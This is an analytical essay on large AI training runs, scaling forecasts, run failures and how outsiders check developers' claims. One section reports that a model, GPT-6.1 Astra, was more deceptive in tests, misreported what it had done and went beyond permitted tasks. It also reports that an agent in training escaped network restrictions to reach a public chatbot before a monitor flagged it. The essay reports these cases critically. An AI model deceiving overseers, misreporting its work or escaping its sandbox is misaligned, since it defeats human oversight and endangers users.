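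The team can also check its forecast during the run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss after about a third of its training. In a run of 90 to 165 days, the team could make this estimate after 30 to 55 days and, if the estimated loss is far too high, stop the run and save most of the money.

For the invented example, a credible forecast might give a loss of 2.21 ± 0.01 at C = 100, 2.07 ± 0.02 at C = 1,000 and 1.97 ± 0.04 at C = 10,000. The team would also name the text it will use to measure the loss, describe the data and training recipe, and give separate, wider ranges for the tasks that the buyers care about. It would state in advance what it will do if an intermediate run falls outside the forecast range. If the loss at C = 1,000 came out at 2.12, for instance, the team would have to explain the difference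 and make a new forecast before anyone paid for the full run.

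## When a result fails at full scale

Developers seldom publish accounts of large runs that went wrong. The public evidence comes from university groups that can afford only medium-sized models, a few candid technical reports, and journalists with sources inside the companies. This evidence is enough to distinguish several kinds of failure, which become apparent at very different times.

### Gains that shrink as models grow

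An optimizer is the rule that turns each measured error into small changes to a model's parameters. The standard optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. A newer one, Muon, treats a layer's parameters as a table of numbers and evens out each correction across the table. Some researchers have claimed that Muon trains models twice as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of about 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model size they fitted a curve to AdamW's losses, then worked out how much data AdamW would have needed to match a rival's loss:

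speed-up = data AdamW would need / data the rival used

The best alternatives to AdamW, including Muon, had a speed-up of about 1.4 on the smallest models and about 1.1 on the largest. On a final run costing $390 million, a speed-up of 1.4 would save about $111 million, and one of 1.1 about $35 million. The actual saving may be less than $35 million, because the speed-up is based on the amount of data used and leaves out the extra calculation in each Muon step. Good engineering can keep the extra calculation below 10 percent, but 10 percent would cancel a speed-up of 1.1. The largest Muon model also did no better than AdamW's on ten benchmarks, averaging 66.98 against 67.15.

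Wen and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to both optimizers and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They did not train a model of that size to check.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. They worked out how to apply µP, a method for carrying settings from small models to large ones, to each optimizer. They also set weight decay, which slowly shrinks the parameters, in inverse proportion to a model's width. Muon and two related optimizers then kept a speed-up of nearly 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, though the speed-up quickly disappeared as models grew if the wrong scaling rules were used.

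Poor settings could explain at least part of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They calculated the settings for their largest models from those of smaller models, and they checked the calculation with a full search only for AdamW. If Muon's calculated settings were slightly off, Muon would have looked worse at the largest size for a reason that had little to do with the optimizer itself.

Neither team trained a model near frontier size, but several developers have since used Muon on much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a modified version that did better than the original, and cites two other models, GLM 5 and Kimi K3, whose developers found the same. These developers' choice of Muon makes a reversal at 7 billion parameters look unlikely. It doesn't show how much Muon saves at full size, because a developer who trains one huge model with Muon has no equally large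 AdamW model to compare it with.

A shrinking gain is easiest to see before the final run, in a series of comparisons at increasing sizes. If the final run's loss is a little higher than hoped, nobody can tell which of the dozens of changes to the recipe has stopped helping. Comparing partly trained models is also risky. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers' loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so the optimizer that was ahead halfway sometimes finished behind.

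### Ideas that only pay off in large models

Small experiments can also understate the benefit of a good idea. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results to the compute that developers used in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

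The models had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is very rough, though the direction of the trend is better supported. A laboratory that tried both designs only on tiny models would have seen that the transformer was better, but not that its advantage was large enough to justify reorganising the whole programme around it.

Most of the other changes tested, such as different normalisation layers and ways of representing word order, seemed to help about equally at every size. This is good news for anyone who relies on small experiments, because most proposed improvements are of this modest kind. But the gains overlapped, so multiplying the separate improvements together gave a total of 21.7, when the measured total was 7.9. A programme that multiplied its results this way could overstate its progress almost threefold, even if every result was genuine and transferred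 to the large model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason why so much progress has favoured large models. Developers were expanding their compute throughout this period, so they may have looked for methods that work better with more of it. If that is right, a country with fewer chips might find methods that suit smaller models, provided its researchers stop copying the leaders.

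Wrongly rejecting an idea is the hardest failure to detect, because no disappointing run follows. The programme carries on without the idea, and its managers may learn of their mistake only when a rival uses the idea successfully.

### Kimi K2's attention scores

The Chinese company Moonshot AI had a different kind of trouble with Muon. Its researchers had reported that Muon was twice as efficient as AdamW on models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They then wanted to use it for Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token.

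Before predicting the next word, a transformer scores how relevant each earlier word is. It multiplies a list of numbers for the current word, the query, by a list for the earlier word, the key. The score is

S = (q · k) / √d

where q is the query, k is the key and d is the length of each list. The model then exponentiates the scores, so very large ones can make training unstable. The loss may suddenly jump, and in bad cases it never recovers.

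*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes a medium-sized trial of a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them used for each token. The largest attention scores soon passed 1,000, which happened less often with the AdamW optimizer. Neither of the usual remedies was suitable. One limited the scores only after the underlying numbers had grown too large, and the other didn't work with the model's form of attention.

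The engineers therefore added a correction called QK-Clip. A transformer has many separate scoring units, or heads. If the largest score in a head exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies the weights that produce the queries and keys by

√(τ / S_max)

For example, if τ is 100 and the largest score is 400, it halves both sets of weights, which lowers that score to 100. Only a few heads needed this, so the engineers applied it only to those heads. They also checked in smaller runs that it did not make the model worse.

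Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no jumps in the loss. Its largest scores quickly rose to the limit of 100 and stayed there until about 30 percent of the way through training, when they settled at lower values. Moonshot didn't train a second trillion-parameter model without QK-Clip, so nobody knows for certain whether K2 would have failed without it. But the scores stayed at the limit for so long that QK-Clip probably helped.

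The trial also used far less compute than K2 itself. Moonshot's charts cover about 15,000 training steps for the trial and more than 200,000 for K2. If each step processed a similar amount of text, the trial took roughly 2 percent of K2's compute. The engineers found a problem in the trial that their smaller models had not revealed, and fixed it before training K2. Another developer has since adopted the correction, according to *Motif 3* (2026), and checks the scores every 10 steps.

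### Restarting a run

Other teams have had instability in the middle of a large run. Engineers regularly save checkpoints, so when the loss jumps they can go back to an earlier one and continue from there. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes trying this on very large models, including one with more than a trillion parameters. It helped for a while, but the jumps came back because going back to a checkpoint didn't remove their cause.

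They traced the jumps to extreme values in the parts of the model that send each token to different groups of parameters. The routing itself seemed to make these values worse. When their software now detects a jump, it goes back a short way in training, continues with a modified routing method, and later returns to normal training. They also limited how large certain internal values could become. According to the report, the extra overhead was negligible and the models performed no worse.

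Going back costs more the longer a fault goes unnoticed:

cost of fault = cost per day × days between the last sound checkpoint and the discovery

At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, the training run lasted about 122 days and cost about $3.2 million a day. A fault that engineers catch within a day would waste around $3 million. If the fault was in the training data from the beginning and they noticed it after 60 days, they would have to restart from the untrained model, wasting more than $190 million.

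### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

Something like this seems to have happened to OpenAI. Its planned successor to GPT-4 was code-named Orion. Many people expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, hoped for one around mid-2024.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, both of which fell short of the researchers' hopes. A run in mid-2023, which also tested a new design, went so slowly that a larger version seemed likely to take far too long. OpenAI went back to small experiments, then began another large run in May 2024, which it expected to last until November.

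After this run started, the researchers found that their data was less varied than they had thought. According to the newspaper, the smaller experiments had not revealed the problem, and OpenAI had already spent too much time and money to start again. The team looked for more varied data to add while the run continued. The account relies on unnamed sources, but the explanation is believable. A small model trains on only a sample of the text, and that sample may contain little repetition even when the full collection used to train a large model contains a lot.

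OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In a recorded discussion that April, its engineers gave a more favourable account. They had begun planning about two years earlier, aiming for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, and they believed they had achieved it. They admitted that the work took more people and time than expected. They also said that a fault in standard software for adding numbers had caused occasional crashes well into the run. The crashes seemed to be several unrelated problems until one correction stopped them all.

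These accounts are compatible. Nobody can measure "ten times smarter" directly, and the engineers explained it mostly in terms of effective compute, meaning the compute an older method would have needed for the same result. A model can meet such a target and still disappoint the people who have to sell it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI reported 36.7 percent for GPT-4.5 and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, but 87.3 percent for o3-mini, a smaller model it had trained to work through problems step by step.

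GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times its price for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API in July 2025.

OpenAI published a numerical forecast for GPT-4 but not for GPT-4.5, so outsiders can't say whether GPT-4.5's loss missed its target. The researchers apparently knew about the data problem during training. The public heard about it roughly seven months after the run began, and first saw what the model could do when it was released more than two months later.

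### GPT-5 and the cheaper route

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains what OpenAI did next. A model first learns to predict text, then goes through later stages of training known together as post-training. Developers once used about 100 times as much compute on the first stage as on post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to use much more compute productively in post-training, chiefly through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could then cut the first stage to a tenth of its size and get the same performance.

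It illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million in the first stage and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would be enough for a model whose first stage cost $20 million, so the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. These are illustrative round numbers, and Epoch AI itself thinks GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than $500 million. The saving also varies by benchmark and leaves out the cost of the experiments needed to develop the new methods.

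OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company chose a smaller model because experiments on a large one would have been slower and more expensive, and because it didn't have enough suitable training problems. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI was under pressure to move quickly. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, apparently with less compute in its final training run.

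Epoch AI inferred this explanation from public evidence, without access to OpenAI's plans. If the explanation is correct, GPT-4.5 failed mainly because a better use of the money appeared while OpenAI was training it. Small experiments on the original recipe could not have revealed this, however carefully OpenAI ran them. Only people working on a different method could have warned of it, and OpenAI employed such people.

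Large runs may still be needed despite this saving in compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of the first stage's compute would match it after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5. A programme that gave up building larger clusters after seeing GPT-5 succeed could have drawn the wrong lesson.

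### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found another kind of problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

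Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop partway through. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. These strengths and faults may be related, since training a model to persist through obstacles could also teach it to treat limits on its authority as obstacles. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and continue to refine the underlying model.

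A manager who looked only at the loss and the task completion rate would probably have approved the release. OpenAI found the fault because it had separate tests for honesty and for staying within limits, and could compare the results with the previous model's. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Without the names or the scores, outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

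It is also unclear whether the model's size contributed to the behaviour. The reports do not give GPT-6.1's size or the amount of compute it used. A change in the rewards during post-training could produce the same behaviour in a model no bigger than the last one, and OpenAI might then be able to reproduce it in a small experiment. OpenAI can't do this if the behaviour appears only in models above a certain ability.

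Developers can sometimes catch bad behaviour during training. On 20 September, while OpenAI was training another model, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That is faster than waiting for a finished model, but it is a long time to leave an agent running after it has got out. The monitor could raise the alert because contacting an outside service leaves a record. Developers have to test deliberately for a slight increase in dishonesty, because it leaves no such record.

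### Does a large run bring back the nuclear problem?

König and colleagues write that developers now make decisions at a scale where "models can only be trained once". That seems much like the position of a country with material for a handful of bombs. Full-scale runs are few, slow and too expensive to repeat with one thing changed. Orion's researchers had to carry on even after they found a fault in their data.

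The two kinds of trial still differ in several ways, and rising costs affect some of these differences more than others.

| Point of comparison | Explosive nuclear test | Full-scale training run | Effect of rising cost on a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials at intermediate size | None for a complete bomb below the critical mass | Possible at almost any size | Each costs more, but stays a small share of the total |
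| Watching the trial | Under a second of data, which scientists study afterwards | Months of loss and internal measurements | None; early warning becomes more valuable |
| Going back to an earlier point | Impossible | Possible from any saved checkpoint | Little for late faults, severe for faults present from the start |
| What is left | Measurements and debris | A working model | The model remains, but may be too expensive to run |
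| Repeating the trial | New device, new shaft | Full price again | Severe, unless budgets grow as fast |
| Learning from rivals | Tremors, fallout, public claims | Released models that outsiders can test | Depends on what rivals release |

The ability to watch a run as it happens is the difference most likely to last. Measuring the loss takes almost no extra computation, however large the model, but it reveals only some faults. It would have shown the jumps in DeepSeek's models, and perhaps the effects of Orion's repetitive data, but not that GPT-6.1 was giving users false accounts of its work.

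Intermediate runs should also remain in use as programmes become more expensive. A trial like Moonshot's, at around 2 percent of the final cost, would take $8 million of a $390 million programme and $200 million of a $10 billion one. Skipping the larger trial would be foolish, though its cost could tempt a hurried director, because the run it protects is also more expensive.

A disappointing model has some value even if few people want to pay for it, because developers can continue training it or use its output to train smaller models. Livermore got no weapon from its failed Koon test, although its scientists learned from the measurements what had gone wrong. The advantage of a failed model over a failed nuclear test shrinks as models grow, because larger models cost more to use. Within months of GPT-4.5's release, most customers were avoiding it because of its price.

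Rivals' results are less dependable. Outsiders could use o3-mini and GPT-4.5 side by side and see that the cheaper model was better at mathematics. Nuclear powers also learned from each other, though with more difficulty. Once the United States had used the bomb, every other government knew that one was possible, and in 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive debris that revealed the first Soviet test. If AI developers keep their strongest models to themselves, a programme will have to judge itself against rumours and published scores, much as nuclear planners did. A rival's success also doesn't show how the rival achieved it.

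The comparison with nuclear weapons is closest when developers try to work out why a run failed. Suppose a new model falls short after they have changed the optimizer, the data and the design together. To be sure which change was responsible, they would need further full-size runs, each with one change removed. At $390 million each, three such runs would cost nearly $1.2 billion. They can train smaller models instead, but if the problem appears only at full size, they have to reason from the records of a single run. The designers of Castle Bravo had to do the same with far poorer records.

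When a run fails, its share of the budget matters more than its price. GPT-4.5 took about 8 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending for the year, so the company could withstand the disappointing result and succeed with a different approach within six months of the release. A ministry that had put its only cluster and most of a year into the same run would have had no second approach under way. It would also have had a strong reason to call the result a success, and could have done so quite easily because GPT-4.5 was better than its predecessor.

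## Checking a programme's claims from outside

How well outsiders can test a ministry's claim of success depends on what the ministry shares. It can release the model, sell access to it, publish a score but withhold the model, or describe a system that nobody outside has used.

### Released weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights (its parameters) can test the model privately, with their own questions, as often as they like, and the developer can't swap in a better model for the test. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes and runs comfortably on four H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, a day of testing costs $192.

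In September 2024 outside tests contradicted the claims made for Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, who ran a small company called HyperWrite, had adapted the model from Meta's Llama 3.1. According to VentureBeat, he announced it on 5 September as "the world's top open-source model". Two days later Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, reported that the released version did no better than the older Llama 3 on a test of general knowledge, and much worse than Llama 3.1.

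Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when the weights were uploaded to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This was possible, and a bad file alone doesn't prove a claim false. Artificial Analysis then tested a private version over the internet and found it impressive, though still short of the original claims. The firm admitted that it could not verify which model it had been testing, in a statement that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*. A later public release again did much worse. According to The Decoder (2024), Shumer apologised but said he would keep working on the method.

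Outsiders who download a model's weights still cannot see what it was trained on. If the training data included the test questions, a fault known as contamination, the model's score is inflated. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave the models the first 60 percent of each question from a public mathematics benchmark and asked them to complete the text. The Decoder reports that one Qwen model reproduced the missing part 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model of similar size. Qwen's results dropped sharply on questions it had not seen. The check requires only a few hundred short answers, so almost anybody can run it.

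### K2 Think

Critics can go further if they also have the training data, as they did with K2 Think. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi, released the model in September 2025. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues claimed that the model, which has 32 billion parameters, matched or beat much larger ones.

Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich published a detailed criticism. They searched the training data for the test questions and found at least 87 of the 173 problems in one mathematics benchmark. The developers had averaged this benchmark with three other mathematics benchmarks of 30 questions each, counting every question equally, so the contaminated one made up about two thirds of the result (173 of 263 questions). Some of the programming questions were in the training data too.

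The ETH researchers also objected to the comparison with other models. K2 Think made three attempts at each problem, and a second model helped it plan and chose the best answer. Its rivals had one attempt and no help. If a model is right with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.6 and three attempts, this is 94 percent. The real gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the judge sometimes picks the wrong answer. Even so, the gain can easily exceed the gap between two good models.

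The developers do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. In their favour, their report presented K2 Think as a "reasoning system" and described the extra steps as part of it, so a customer who used the whole system would benefit from them. That justifies the score, but not the comparison with rivals that had no such help, and it doesn't address the charge of contamination. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) announced a successor in January, with links to its data and code, so outsiders can run the same search on it.

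MBZUAI was unusually easy to criticise because it had been unusually open. If a state programme kept its training data secret, outsiders might never learn of the same fault, and the programme would look more competent than MBZUAI.

### A paid interface

Most leading developers keep their model weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. Testers can still ask new questions, but they have to trust the company about which model is answering. It could route their questions to a stronger model, or give ordinary customers a cheaper one. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University compared 31 commercial interfaces for Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. The usual reason is probably cost-cutting rather than fraud, but a programme with a reputation to protect could deliberately mislead testers in the same way.

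A company can also keep the questions it receives and train its next model on them. A model that can search the web can look up answers even if it hasn't seen the questions before. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that find test questions posted online with their answers and copy the answers. Testers can reduce both problems by writing new questions, blocking websites that host benchmarks and reading the record of what the model looked up.

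The number of questions determines how precise a test is. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 8.9 percentage points with 30 questions and 2.2 with 500. At 10,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, 500 answers would cost $50. Hiring experts to write 500 good questions that have never appeared online would cost far more.

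Tests in which a model has to act over many steps are much more expensive. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives 12 results for the model, which cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each and roughly $359,000 in total. That total is less than 0.1 percent of the estimated price of training GPT-4.5.

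ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own tools. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's tools also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With these tools, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best standard result.

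In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reasonably argued that the standard set-up held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by throwing away its reasoning. Customers who use OpenAI's tools don't have this problem. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it treats every company's model alike, and now publishes both scores with labels.

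Both numbers are therefore sound, but many people compared them badly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison between 99.9 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, which the publication had printed itself. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still much higher. The popular comparison would have misled anyone who wanted to know how much of the improvement came from the model.

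### A score without the model

If a programme publishes a score but no model, outsiders have only its own account of the test. The programme could have invented the number, but it can usually make its results look better without doing so. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a team that reports the best of three runs gains about 1.7 points on average, and one that reports the best of ten gains about 3.1. A team can also choose favourable benchmarks, compare its model with old versions of its rivals' models, or, as Meta did with Llama 4, test a different model from the one it releases.

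A careful reader can catch some of this in a day or two at almost no cost. OpenAI's launch page for Astra, for example, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI states that Sol was tested "without production safeguards" and does not clearly state whether Astra was too, which it could clarify in one sentence. If Astra was tested with safeguards, they may account for some of the improvement.

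Leading companies seem to report ordinary scores fairly honestly. When Epoch AI ran their models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its results generally agreed with those the developers had published. But those companies knew that anyone with an account could repeat the test. A programme that never lets outsiders use its model runs less risk of being caught if it exaggerates, so the companies' record is weak evidence of how honest such a programme will be.

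The full set of answers is the most useful thing to request, along with the model version, the settings and the number of attempts. Reviewers can then mark a sample themselves. They still can't tell whether the model produced the answers, so an important claim needs a supervised test on new questions.

### Claims about unreleased systems

Some claims about secret models come with evidence that people can examine without access to the model. A mathematical proof is the best example, because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. OpenAI has used unreleased models to attempt hundreds of open problems, and outsiders have had mixed success in checking the results.

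In October 2025, outsiders needed almost no time to check a claim about GPT-5. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, objected right away. The site's label "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, which was useful, but it had not solved the problems.

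A fairer test began on 5 February 2026, when 11 mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems to attempt within about a week. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but experts had rejected one it had been confident about. OpenAI admitted that people had chosen the best of a few attempts on some problems. Scientific American later wrote that companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models on these problems. Outsiders who tested only the public models would therefore have underestimated what the companies could do.

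Later claims came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Once the proof is in Lean, the check itself is cheap. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains three things that still need attention:

- The proof may assume extra axioms, which a reader can list with a simple command.
- It may contain a placeholder for a step that nobody has proved.
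- The statement in Lean may differ from the one in the title, and only a person who understands both can tell.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. It credited a model considerably more capable than Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Scientific American wrote that the solution's Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness".

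Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes an estimate that is stronger in the paper than in the code. The certificate therefore doesn't show that the written proof is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result is probably correct, but mathematicians who want to understand it may be studying the wrong argument.

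### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some only to clarify assumptions or correct a citation.

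It is unclear who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, the quick withdrawal shows that its own checks work, though OpenAI would have done better to run them before publication.

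Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4 percent, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has checked most of them. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts near his own field and found seven relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof.

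The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed a month to check each of the 372 groups, checking them all would take 31 years of work. Poor writing makes checking harder. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

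OpenAI was more open about its failures in October than in the summer. When it announced ten mathematical results around the start of August, Willison (2026) pointed out that nobody knew how many other problems it had tried. In October it said it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of manuscripts answered one problem, the published results would cover about 9 percent of them. The model's true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it thought insignificant, or lower, if many of the proofs are wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too.

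On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. In one, it claimed to have disproved a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version at once, and that three specialists, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, will coordinate the review. But OpenAI withheld its 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists considers it. Nobody else can check that proof for mistakes until the committee publishes it, though the committee may be right to be cautious.

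Disputes over credit are harder to settle than disputes over proofs. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that month that a group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work, but to find out what Claude contributed, an investigator would need the group's earlier notes and the full record of what it told Claude.

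### When the benchmark is wrong

An independent test is reliable only if its questions and answers are sound, and faults in a popular benchmark can last far longer than a false claim about a model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that human reviewers checked before its release in August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of them that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 percent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

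About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16 percent, are faulty. A model that wrote only correct code could in principle lose up to 16 points, while one that had memorised the expected solutions could pass the faulty problems. For a year and a half, companies had announced gains of a few points on this benchmark as evidence of progress. Others had already reported individual faults, but the scores were still widely used.

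FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had similar trouble. In June 2026, about 19 months after the benchmark appeared, Epoch AI published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest group shrank from 50 problems to 43. Some of the errors would not have changed a model's score, but scores from before and after the correction are not comparable.

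These errors are easy to overlook while models are weak. If every model fails a problem, people assume the problem is hard. The remaining failures look suspicious only when models solve nearly everything else. A programme's managers can look for these errors earlier by having experts solve a random sample of the problems without seeing the official answers.

A measurement can also stop working because models have become too capable for it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. In June 2026 it obtained three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust. Quoting only one would have given a false impression of precision.

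### How long false claims lasted

The table shows how long it took to refute the claims above and those in the nuclear cases. Some objections were only partial. For the two benchmarks, the time runs until the organisation concerned published its audit or correction.

| Claim | What outsiders could examine | What challenged it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open problems, October 2025 | Earlier papers | Bloom's objection | Almost at once |
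| 722 mathematics manuscripts, 6 October 2026 | Manuscripts, some Lean code | OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October | 1 day |
| Reflection 70B, 5 September 2024 | Weights | Independent test on 7 September | 2 days |
| K2 Think matches much larger models, September 2025 | Weights, training data, report | ETH Zurich's criticism | Days |
| OpenAI's attempt at a set research problem, February 2026 | Written proof | Experts rejected it | About a week |
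| Claude's role in an enzyme discovery, 23 September 2026 | Public accounts | Copenhagen group's objection | A week at most |
| Lean code certifies the Navier–Stokes paper, 8 September 2026 | Paper and code | Cambridge study on 6 October | 28 days |
| SWE-bench Verified marks code correctly, August 2024 | Problems and tests | OpenAI's audit, February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath's problems are sound, November 2024 | A few sample problems | Epoch AI's correction, June 2026 | 19 months |
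| India's thermonuclear yield, May 1998 | Ground tremors | Foreign seismologists, then Santhanam | Months, then 11 years |
| X-ray laser results, December 1983 (private letter) | Almost nothing | Press report, October 1987 | 3 years 10 months |
| Britain's H-bomb, mid-1957 | Announcements | Historians, 1990s | Over 30 years |

Most of the AI claims were publicly challenged within a month, while the British and X-ray laser claims lasted for years. This is partly because AI experiments are fast, but also because outsiders had access to the evidence. Artificial Analysis could test Reflection 70B because Shumer had released it, and the ETH researchers could search data that anyone could download. If Britain had published its measurements in 1957, physicists would quickly have seen that the yields were too low. Foreign scientists questioned India's claim within months because India couldn't keep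 the tremors secret.

A state that keeps its model, data and test results secret could therefore protect a false claim about AI for as long as Britain protected its claim about the H-bomb. Customers and soldiers might reveal that the system works badly, but only if the state lets them use it and talk about it.

The table also leaves out every false claim that nobody has caught. If outsiders refuted 30 of 100 false claims in a median of three days and never refuted the other 70, a table of refutations would still show a median of three days. For recent claims, the table can include only quick refutations. An AI claim from 2024 that takes 30 years to refute can't appear until 2054, whereas historians have had almost 70 years to work on the British tests.

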